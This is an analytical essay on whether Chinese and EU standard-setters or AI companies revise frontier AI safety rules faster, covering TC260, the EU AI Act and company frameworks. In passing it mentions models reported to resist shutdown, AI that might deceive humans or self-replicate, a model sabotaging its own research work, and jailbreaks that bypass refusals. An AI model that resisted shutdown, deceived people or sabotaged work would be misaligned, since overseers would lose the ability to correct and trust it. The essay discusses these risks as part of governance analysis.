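# Whether state standard-setters can keep pace with frontier AI capabilities

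## How state standards and company safety frameworks are written and revised

State standard-setters and AI developers both write safety rules for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. State standard-setters are regulators, or standards committees acting under state authority, that write safety requirements for AI. A company framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable models.

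State standard-setters and AI companies both have to revise their texts as models improve, and observers disagree about which will do it well. Some argue that regulators and standards committees know too little and revise too slowly to set safety duties for frontier models. This is a version of the pacing problem, the claim that law and standards change more slowly than the technology they govern. Others reply that developers' own policies change quickly because companies adjust them to suit commercial timing.

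Both claims can be checked against the records of TC260, a Chinese committee, and of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. TC260 has issued an AI safety framework every September since 2024. The three companies published the earliest company frameworks, in 2023 and 2024.

### TC260 and the Cyberspace Administration of China

China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) drafts the country's cybersecurity and AI safety standards. It formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, which runs the national standards system, according to the lawyer Liza Mark in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (2024). On AI, however, it works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states that the committee organised the drafting and the CAC guided it. The Carnegie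 Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes the CAC as China's most powerful regulator of online services, data and AI, and even lists TC260 among the organisations under it.

This tie explains some of the committee's speed. By 2025 the CAC had issued binding rules on generative AI and was in no hurry to add more, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on that year's release. On this reading, the regulator maintains its influence through TC260's yearly updates. If that is right, the framework partly stands in for new law, and the time between its versions is little evidence of how fast China can change a legal duty.

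### Four kinds of Chinese text, from fastest to slowest

The AI Safety Governance Framework (the TC260 Framework) is among the quicker of these documents to be written and revised. It sorts risks into three classes: those inherent in the technology, such as fabricated output; those that arise in use, such as automated cyberattacks; and wider effects on society, up to the loss of human control. It also lists technical and administrative countermeasures, with guidelines for developers, deployers and users. Version 3.0 grades risks by the setting in which a system is used, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use.

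Research institutes, state technical centres and companies draft the TC260 Framework together. A state computer-emergency centre organised the drafting of version 2.0, and TC260 organised that of 3.0. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of the latest release, lists the China Academy of Cyberspace and the CAC's own data and technology centre among the drafters. Neither that notice nor the CAC's announcement of version 2.0 mentions a public comment period or approval by anyone beyond TC260 and the CAC. This light procedure fits the Framework's limited legal force. Mark calls the first version "non-binding yet helpful guidance". The Carnegie Endowment also regards the text as non-binding, but suggests that it may preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

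TC260 intends its framework to keep up with AI. One of the principles in version 3.0 is a governance mechanism that "runs alongside" the technology and improves continuously. Li Yangchun, a researcher at the China Academy of Cyberspace, went further in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, saying that this mechanism ensures the framework and the technology advance in step. Li's institution helped write the framework, so the remark is better read as a statement of the aim than as evidence that TC260 has met it.

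Practice guides are technical documents that TC260's secretariat organises and issues to help organisations apply laws and standards. For example, ministry data centres, state laboratories, banks and technology companies wrote TC260's draft guide on the safe use of AI applications, *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), which the secretariat then released for comment. The secretariat can issue the final text itself, without the outside approval that a national standard needs. Practice guides are not binding either. In May 2026 the committee published another guideline, on ethics and safety. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines*, a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards, says the guideline "does not create new rules". The guideline collects existing law and common industry practice into a reference, chiefly for smaller firms.

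The draft guide on AI applications also shows how the four kinds of text fit together. An organisation planning to use AI would first identify its risks using the TC260 Framework and grade them on a five-level scale. It would then consult national standards for details on testing, training data and computing platforms. These references can become outdated when one document changes. The draft, dated January 2026, refers readers to version 2.0 of the TC260 Framework, which TC260 replaced that September.

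National standards are slower and carry more weight. China has two main kinds, recommended (prefixed GB/T) and mandatory (prefixed GB). Technical committees such as TC260 do much of the drafting for both, and both go out for public comment, but the approval process differs. Under the Standardization Law, revised in 2017, the national standards authority issues recommended standards. For mandatory ones, the responsible government departments propose the standard and organise the drafting, and the State Council (China's cabinet) or a body it authorises approves the result. Firms must comply with mandatory standards, while the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones, although a law or contract can make those binding.

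China has already taken one AI requirement from draft to mandatory standard. SESEC's *China Releases AI Safety Governance Framework* recorded that TC260 was seeking public comment on four draft standards for generative AI when its first Framework came out in September 2024. The drafts covered the basic security of services, the labelling of training data by human annotators, the security of training data, and the marking of AI-generated content. All four became national standards numbered 2025. The first three are recommended, and the fourth, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory. The 2026 draft guide follows this distinction, so organisations should "refer to" the recommended standard on service security but "meet" the mandatory one on marking. The mandatory standard concerns how services mark synthetic content and does not address the dangerous capabilities at the centre of the company frameworks.

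### What a company framework contains

A company safety framework is essentially a developer's promise to have certain protections in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. This condition is called a capability threshold, and it describes the level of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention when connected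 to laboratory equipment.

OpenAI first uses automated tests to check whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it sets in advance the score that would suggest it has. If it needs more evidence, it runs "deep dives", which can include studies in a real laboratory or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better tools and techniques may later draw more out of it. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, weighs the results together with other evidence, so no test result is decisive by itself.

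The safeguards OpenAI must apply depend on that judgement. At High, it must sufficiently minimise the risk before it deploys the model. It may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how customers use it, restrict access to trusted users, and protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft. At Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development. The 2025 text does not list the Critical safeguards, but OpenAI committed to halting further development of such a model until it had specified them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so.

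Anthropic uses similar thresholds but ties them less tightly to particular protections. Earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defined "AI Safety Levels", each with its own list of required controls. The company came to see these lists as too rigid for future capabilities. For each threshold, it now states what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do, which is usually to make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report describing its models' abilities, the protections in place and the remaining risk.

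Anthropic now puts much of the working detail in its Risk Reports and a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, where it can change its practices without amending the policy itself. The number of policy versions will therefore understate how often the company's safeguards change. Counting versions of TC260's framework has the same problem, because the committee updates its practice guides and standards separately.

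Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is also based on thresholds, which the company calls Critical Capability Levels. Some company frameworks, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, also have a competitor clause, which makes a developer's safeguards depend on what rival developers do.

### Who may change a company framework

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with the power to elect directors, but the policy gives the trust no veto. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log. It also keeps past versions on its website, with the changes marked (Anthropic, 2026).

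OpenAI gives fewer people authority over changes to its safety framework. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members and may act without the group's participation. The board can reverse a decision. OpenAI commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year, though a review need not lead to a new version.

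Neither company has to hold a public comment period or obtain outside approval, which is the most obvious reason a company can rewrite its rules in weeks. It also means that each company controls the rules that bind it. Governments have begun to attach legal duties to these policies, and the companies have so far tended to address those duties in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that links its practices to California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. When requirements go beyond its policy, Anthropic also handles them elsewhere.

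### What "keeping pace" means

A yearly update may look fast and still arrive late, so it helps to split "keeping pace" into four delays.

The first delay is the time between a model gaining a capability and the people who write the rules learning about it. A developer can test its own model before release, but a committee may have to rely on what others disclose. In version 3.0, for example, TC260 attributes its account of models that resisted shutdown to industry reports.

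The next delay is in agreeing what to require, which committees are known for. According to SESEC, TC260's plan for a whole system of AI safety standards was still preliminary in 2024 after three rounds of public comment. Companies face this delay too. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research twice in 2026 and acknowledged that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

The third delay is the time between agreement and publication. A company can publish within days, while a national standard must first be formally approved. The fourth delay is the time it takes to make the requirement binding, so that someone other than its author can enforce it. The TC260 Framework cannot become binding by itself, because its content must first be written into a mandatory standard or a regulation. A company framework takes effect inside the company at once, but unless a law backs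 it, the company can release itself from its commitments.

The delays can come in a different order. Rule-writers can agree on a threshold before any model reaches it, as OpenAI did when it described Critical cybersecurity capability more than a year before Astra. This saves time only if they also agree on the safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

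Measuring any of these delays requires an independent record of what models could do and when. The evaluation organisation METR developed one such measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and the model may work much faster. Evaluators estimate the time horizon by timing skilled people on a range of tasks and giving the same tasks to a model. The measure yields a single number for each model, so evaluators can track it over several years and compare the trend with the dates of the documents. However, it rests largely on software tasks, and only tests designed for the biological weapons threshold can show whether a model can help someone build such a weapon.

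## The case that state standard-setters are too slow and know too little

People who doubt that regulators and standards committees can keep up with frontier AI tend to rely on two older ideas, the Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem. Writers often conflate the two, but a faster committee would solve only the pacing problem.

### Collingridge's dilemma and Marchant's pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma for governments in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can change its course cheaply, but nobody knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is plain, firms and users have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

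Shen (2026) argues that AI worsens this dilemma because of four features: rapid iteration, opaque inner workings, use across many sectors, and weaknesses that cascade from one system to the next. Rapid iteration and opacity plausibly prolong the early period when standard-setters know too little. Wide use and cascading weaknesses make mistakes harder to correct later.

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, describes the pacing problem as a matter of relative speed in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he went further, arguing that the law was, if anything, slowing down while technology accelerated. He described legislatures as often gridlocked, regulation as ossified and courts as extremely slow. As a result, he argued, some problems fall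 under increasingly obsolete rules and others have no meaningful oversight.

A legislature that could pass any law overnight would avoid Marchant's problem of slow lawmaking but not Collingridge's problem, because it still would not know what to put in the law. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct, since early forecasts will often be wrong. For a standards committee, the time between versions of a standard therefore matters at least as much as the quality of the first version.

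Regulators can also have good reason to be late. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* notes that a regulator who writes rules at the first sign of an innovation wastes the effort if the innovation fails. Premature rules may also regulate too much or too little. Some of the gap between technology and law is therefore deliberate, and closing it completely would lead to more mistakes.

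### How the argument applies to frontier AI

In July 2026, the United Nations' independent scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 scientists and experts, warned in its first report that AI was advancing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adjust their policies.

For safety duties on frontier models, a standards committee depends on what developers publish, or on what developers' employees who sit on the committee are willing to share. Even a committee that recruits widely may lack people who can write a clause that an auditor can check, which is a different skill from knowing how a model works. Slides in a Council of the European Union document on the standards for the EU's AI Act list the large number of experts new to standards drafting among the difficulties.

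Reaching agreement then takes time, especially in a large committee. The European committee on AI standards brought together more than 300 experts from 24 countries at its meeting in May 2025, supported by over 1,000 more specialists in national committees, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*. This breadth gives a standard much of its legitimacy, but it also leaves the drafters with many comments to resolve before the text can move on.

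By the time a requirement takes effect, its text is already as old as the approval process plus any notice period for firms, and it keeps ageing until the next revision. If a committee settles a draft 18 months before it takes effect and replaces it five years after that date, firms will be following a six-and-a-half-year-old text by the end.

China's Standardization Law also says that standards should generally be reviewed at least every five years. The authorities can simply confirm the old version, however, so a standard can stay unchanged for much longer. *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), a June 2026 notice from the Standardization Administration of China, ordered work on 29 mandatory standards. Of these, 24 are revisions of texts that date from 2003 to 2014. Most cover farm machinery, woodworking machines and other industrial equipment, which change slowly, so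 the age of the texts does not prove neglect. But the five-year rule does not guarantee that an AI standard will stay current, because it only calls for a review.

### China: from TC260-003 to a national standard

China's security requirements for generative AI services are a good test of these claims because TC260 wrote much of the same content twice, first as a technical document (TC260-003) and then as a national standard developed from it. Both support the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, the binding rules China adopted in 2023.

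| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2023 | The CAC and six other agencies promulgate the Interim Measures |
| 11 October 2023 | TC260 publishes a draft of TC260-003, with comments due by 25 October |
| 29 February 2024 | TC260 releases TC260-003 |
| 17 May 2024 | TC260 publishes a draft national standard, with comments due by 22 July |
| 25 April 2025 | The national standards authorities issue GB/T 45654-2025 |
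| 1 November 2025 | GB/T 45654-2025 takes effect |

TC260 finished the technical document less than eight months after the Interim Measures. It saved time on consultation. The public had two weeks to comment on its draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), according to *TC260 Basic Requirements for Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation.

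The national standard took effect 20 months after TC260-003, but little of that time went to the initial drafting. TC260 released a draft in just over eleven weeks. Comments closed about nine weeks later (Geopolitechs, 2024, *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*). Revising and approving the draft took another nine months, ending with the formal issue of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Firms then had six months to prepare.

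The wait mattered less to the affected companies than these dates suggest. Providers that had to file their services with the regulator were already supposed to assess them under TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and submit the results. SESEC's *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements* describes this document, TC260-003, as a supporting document for the Interim Measures. It was already shaping a compulsory procedure, even though it was not a national standard. GB/T 45654-2025 supports the same filing process and is only a recommended standard. It added detail and formal standing, but no general legal duty to comply.

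Most of the added detail concerns how to check compliance. TC260-003 had already set the main pass marks, which the national standard keeps:

- At least 90% of sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks, which range from incitement to overthrow the state to breaches of privacy.
- A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions that it ought to refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of the questions that it ought to answer.

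The final text also adds duties missing from the draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024). Providers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and meet new rules for models that run on a user's device. The drafting organisations included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, so TC260 had access to people who build large models. But Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, found it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures were, given fierce competition and rapid model iteration in the Chinese industry.

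TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might be able to deceive humans or replicate or modify itself, and to focus on the danger that people might use generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. This passage is the part of TC260-003 closest to the capability thresholds in company frameworks. The opening section of the May 2024 draft no longer included it, and the final standard does not contain it.

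TC260 was still interested in these risks. Less than four months after publishing that draft, it covered weapons knowledge and loss of control in the first TC260 Framework, which is non-binding. The committee may have removed the sentence on deception and self-replication because it did not know how to turn the warning into something an assessor could check. The sentence came with no test, whereas a provider can check for prohibited content by sampling a thousand answers and counting how many contain it. If so, the removal supports the claim that standard-setters know too little. But TC260 may instead have decided that the risks were too remote for a standard about public chatbots and image generators, and the texts do not show which explanation is right.

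Some parts of GB/T 45654-2025 have also become outdated faster than others. TC260 advised providers to update their lists of banned keywords at least weekly and their test questions at least monthly, so the material that dates fastest is outside the fixed text. It is harder to change what the tests cover, which is mostly the content that a service produces. That suits a chatbot better than an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Less than eight months after the standard took effect, the Standardization Administration of China ordered a separate mandatory standard for agents. The need for another standard so soon is good evidence of the pacing problem.

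### Europe: late standards and a postponed law

The European record reflects worse on the committees. The EU AI Act sets legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duties. Without the standards, companies must still comply but have to work out for themselves what compliance involves.

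The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in 2023, in request M/593. Their joint committee on AI is called JTC 21. The Act entered into force only on 1 August 2024, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The committee therefore started work before legislators had settled the law that its standards were meant to support, which gave it a head start but meant that the requirements could still change.

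The standards were due by August 2025. That April, CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would extend into 2026. Once the first drafts were ready, they still had to go through rounds of editing, a Commission assessment, consultations and votes. Later that month, a Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the Commission might consider "temporary alternative solutions" to guide companies. The slides in the Council of the European Union document then projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, so companies could expect the standards either just before the deadline or after it.

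Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, the standards bodies' limited resources and a timetable that was already tight. He adds that the committee had to build consensus in one of the largest and most diverse groups European standardisation had seen, and that some of the Act's requirements had no counterpart in existing international work, so the drafters had no text to adapt for them. Only this last reason, and perhaps the complexity of the subject, has much to do with a lack of knowledge. Better funding or a smaller committee would have eased the others.

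In the autumn of 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up their work on AI standards. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication, reports that on 30 September their technical boards put aside any new proposal not directly linked to the Commission's request until the consultation on the requested standards was over. Two weeks later, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an "exceptional package of measures". According to the law firm CMS, the package cut the number of stages before publication and gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group to finish. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

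The standards bodies did not deny that they were departing from their normal method. They defended the change as a way to ensure timely delivery, according to MLex's summary of their statement, *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025). The episode shows that part of the delay came from a procedure the boards could shorten once they were willing to upset their own experts.

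By then the EU was also preparing to change the law, partly to give companies the standards and guidelines before the high-risk duties began, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that the Commission first proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards, but legislators chose fixed dates instead, which apply whether or not the standards are ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, 16 months later than originally planned, and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as toys and medical devices.

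The Council adopted the amendment on 29 June 2026, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July as the date it took effect. The amendment was only just in time, but the EU had still changed a major statute in less than a year, while standards it had requested in 2023 were unfinished. In this case the legislature moved faster than the technical committee, so technical documents are not always the quicker instrument.

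The European delay is strong evidence that consensus committees are slow, but weaker evidence about frontier safety, because the Act's high-risk duties depend mainly on what a system is for. A recruitment tool can fall under them even if it is far from the frontier, while a model that could help someone build a weapon raises different problems. The Act sets separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU wrote the detailed guidance for those duties much faster.

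### Faster rules and what they gave up

Defenders of state rule-making argue that slowness is partly a choice, because officials can move quickly if they accept less detail, consultation or legal force.

China's Interim Measures are the clearest example of binding rules made quickly. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023, took comments for a month, and had the rules in effect by 15 August. It moved this fast partly because it wrote general duties. For example, providers had to use lawful training data and prevent prohibited content, but the Measures did not specify what share of a model's answers had to pass a test. TC260 added that kind of detail in February 2024.

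The CAC also knew this subject well, having regulated online content for years. TC260-003 took its definition of "illegal and unhealthy information" from an earlier regulation on internet content. The state already had a list of what it wanted to forbid and needed to apply it to a new source. No comparable list existed for the dangerous capabilities of frontier models, so the Interim Measures show that China can regulate AI quickly, but not that it can do so in an unfamiliar area.

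The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a better test, because one of its chapters deals with severe risks from the most capable models, including help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Commission's AI Office opened the drafting on 30 September 2024. The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks later than planned but still less than ten months after drafting began.

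The code took less time to write because the independent experts who drafted it, appointed by the AI Office, did not need the consensus on which JTC 21 normally depends. They only had to consider comments on successive drafts from nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society. The code also lost some force because signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties, which began to apply to new general-purpose models in August 2025, but it can show compliance in another way.

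This is the strongest evidence against the claim that public bodies know too little to write about frontier risks at all. Officials may not have had the knowledge themselves, since they borrowed much of it from outside experts and the companies' own frameworks, but the drafting process could incorporate it in less than a year.

China's mandatory standard on marking AI-generated content shows that a fixed, detailed requirement can also be introduced fairly quickly. TC260 was still seeking comments on the draft in September 2024. The authorities issued the final text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), on 28 February 2025 and gave firms six months to adapt before it took effect on 1 September. This mandatory standard took less time from consultation to effect than the recommended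 GB/T 45654-2025, so greater legal force does not always mean a longer wait. Its narrow scope probably helped, since it covers only visible labels and hidden markers in files, and TC260 had already issued a practice guide on the same question in 2023.

The planned standard on agents will be harder to write. The Standardization Administration of China ordered it on 27 June 2026, although the Chinese press reported the decision only in late July. The CAC is in charge, and TC260 will carry out the work. The drafters named so far are the telecoms company China Mobile, a state electronics standards institute and the national computer-emergency centre. None is a leading model developer, whereas many leading developers helped write GB/T 45654-2025.

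The order allows 18 months for the project, the longest period for any of the 29 standards in the notice, compared with eight months for an electric wheelchair standard. If the drafters keep to the schedule, they will finish around the end of 2027. If firms then receive six months' notice, as they did for content marking, the requirements will bind them from mid-2028, about two years after the order. China started early, but the approval does not yet show how quickly it can finish.

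In the meantime TC260 is using documents it can issue more quickly. On 1 July 2026, four days after the order, it issued guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*. Later that month it opened a two-week consultation on a practice guide for interactions between agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements*. As with TC260-003 and content marking, firms first get a quick document to work from, and the formal standard follows. A general AI law is further off. At the end of July, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, was still promising to speed up the legislative process.

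Shortening their procedures has helped state bodies write AI rules a good deal faster. TC260 produced a detailed document within eight months by keeping consultation short, and the EU produced its code within ten by doing without a committee vote. Shorter procedures would not have helped much if these bodies were simply unable to write rules quickly. Most of the delay in these cases is therefore better explained by the time needed for consensus, formal approval and notice to firms than by a failure to understand the technology. A rule that binds companies still needs a fair process, and the experts who objected to the JTC 21 fast track had reason to worry about losing one.

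The criticism that state standard-setters know too little still holds in a narrower form. None of these texts gives a regulator a detailed, compulsory test for a dangerous capability. The EU code comes closest, but its methods are optional, and China removed its one sentence on deception and self-replication before the text became a national standard. The standard on agents would be a natural place for TC260 to cover such risks again. Whether it does, and whether it includes a test that an assessor can run, will be better evidence of what the committee knows than how quickly it finishes.

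## The case that companies revise their own policies to suit commercial timing

Unlike a standards committee, a developer can change its own safety framework without outside agreement, so it can quickly weaken a rule that has become inconvenient. Critics are therefore suspicious of how quickly companies revise their frameworks.

### Why a company's rule may change just when it starts to matter

A company that writes a safety framework also bears the cost of following it. While its models are far below a capability threshold, the company gives up almost nothing by promising to stop at that threshold, and the promise earns goodwill with regulators, customers and recruits. The promise becomes expensive when a model gets close, because the company may have to hold back a finished product, or stop training the next one, while its rivals keep selling theirs.

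A company has most reason to reconsider a promise when keeping it would block a release. It can usually find a respectable technical argument for a change, because every policy of this kind has faults. Even people acting in good faith are more likely to notice faults in a rule that blocks a release they have worked on for months than in one that allows it.

Anthropic acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that work on its safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Williams and Freund, two researchers at the think tank GovAI, argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy gave it a perverse incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause.

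A company may not need to revise its policy to suit commercial timing. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examines which actions OpenAI's policy demands, allows or discourages, and reaches the conclusion in its title. If that conclusion is right, OpenAI's leaders could often use the discretion they already have, without leaving a revision on record.

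If the critics are right, companies' policy revisions should come shortly before releases more often than by chance, and they should loosen requirements that the new model would have had difficulty meeting.

### What the competitor clauses allow

Competitor clauses, which tie a developer's safeguards to its rivals' behaviour, bring commercial pressure into the frameworks openly.

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a clause in its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* under which it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability and does not protect it comparably. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other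 developer's, and share information to support that claim.

The last condition ties OpenAI's safeguards to a rival's rather than to the danger, so if the rival has almost none, OpenAI can meet the condition with very few. The condition on overall risk is a more serious limit, but it also weakens as careless developers multiply, because one more poorly protected model adds less to a risk that is already high.

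Rivals also affect OpenAI's routine decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. OpenAI promises a public acknowledgement only when it formally adjusts its requirements, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence an ordinary release decision without one.

Anthropic has had a competitor clause since 2023. Williams and Freund recount that the original clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely. Anthropic broadened the clause in the second version of its policy. A footnote in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and in a way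 that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* moved the subject from a footnote to an appendix. Williams and Freund point out that the new split between company plans and industry-wide recommendations reversed Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start with a high level of protection that it could lower if rivals did less. It now starts with a lower level and promises to raise it only if rivals do more or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

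Appendix A sets out when Anthropic would do so:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its "highly capable" model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary.
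- If a competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" here means a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which is a very high bar. The first two scenarios also leave out the situation Anthropic says it fears, a close race in which at least one rival has weak protections. The company makes no firm commitment to delay in such a race, though it says it would strongly consider a pause. It concedes it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

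Google DeepMind uses similar reasoning in several places, though it has no separate competitor clause. When a model reaches a threshold for misuse, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) allows the company to consider what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Google may also accept less security than it recommends if its protections match those on comparable models.

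Google's version is looser than OpenAI's because Google does not promise to announce when it has relied on such a comparison and does not have to stay ahead of the rival. Google is more cautious about models that speed up AI research. For these models, it leaves rivals out of the factors it lists for judging deployment safeguards, but it still allows the comparison for security.

This reasoning has a weakness when several companies use it at once. If three developers have equally capable models and each compares itself with the other two, each can truthfully find that its own release adds little risk, even if the three releases together add a great deal. The first developer to reach a threshold has no competitor to compare itself with, so the clauses mainly help those that follow.

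### Three revisions and the reasons the companies gave

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, the security standard that the model would have to meet. ASL-3 is meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights, and Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic activated it. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the standard covered. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders, the employees best placed to steal a model. It defined them as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

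Anthropic said its main worry about chemical and biological weapons was that many people might get access to an unguarded model, more likely through a universal jailbreak (a method of bypassing the model's refusals) than through theft. It therefore thought the few employees capable of stealing the weights made little difference to the risk. For models that automate AI research, the company was more concerned that the system itself might sabotage its work.

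This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on anything that happened in May 2025, so Anthropic could have made it six weeks earlier, when it issued the previous version of its policy. The most likely explanation for the timing is that the company looked closely at the standard once it had to comply. That is compatible with both honest learning and convenience. Anthropic could also have approved temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, so the stricter wording might not have delayed Opus 4 even if the company had been unable to meet it in time.

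OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, one day before it released o3. Under the first version of the framework, a model reached the Critical level if it could "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their interests, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

OpenAI said that persuasion fell outside the scope of its new framework and that many of persuasion's dangers needed a response from society as a whole. The framework covered risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning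 and investigations of misuse.

Mowshowitz found this unconvincing, because the developer must still do its part even if a wider response is needed. The objection is strong for the Critical level, since a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests could plausibly cause harm on the scale that OpenAI set. It is weaker for the models of the time, which had far less influence.

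The timing looks bad, and The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the update followed reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. But the old persuasion category probably would not have blocked o3's release. OpenAI had rated o1 and GPT-4.5 "medium" for persuasion, and the old framework allowed release at that level, so o3 would also have passed unless it was much more persuasive. The change mainly removed a constraint on future models.

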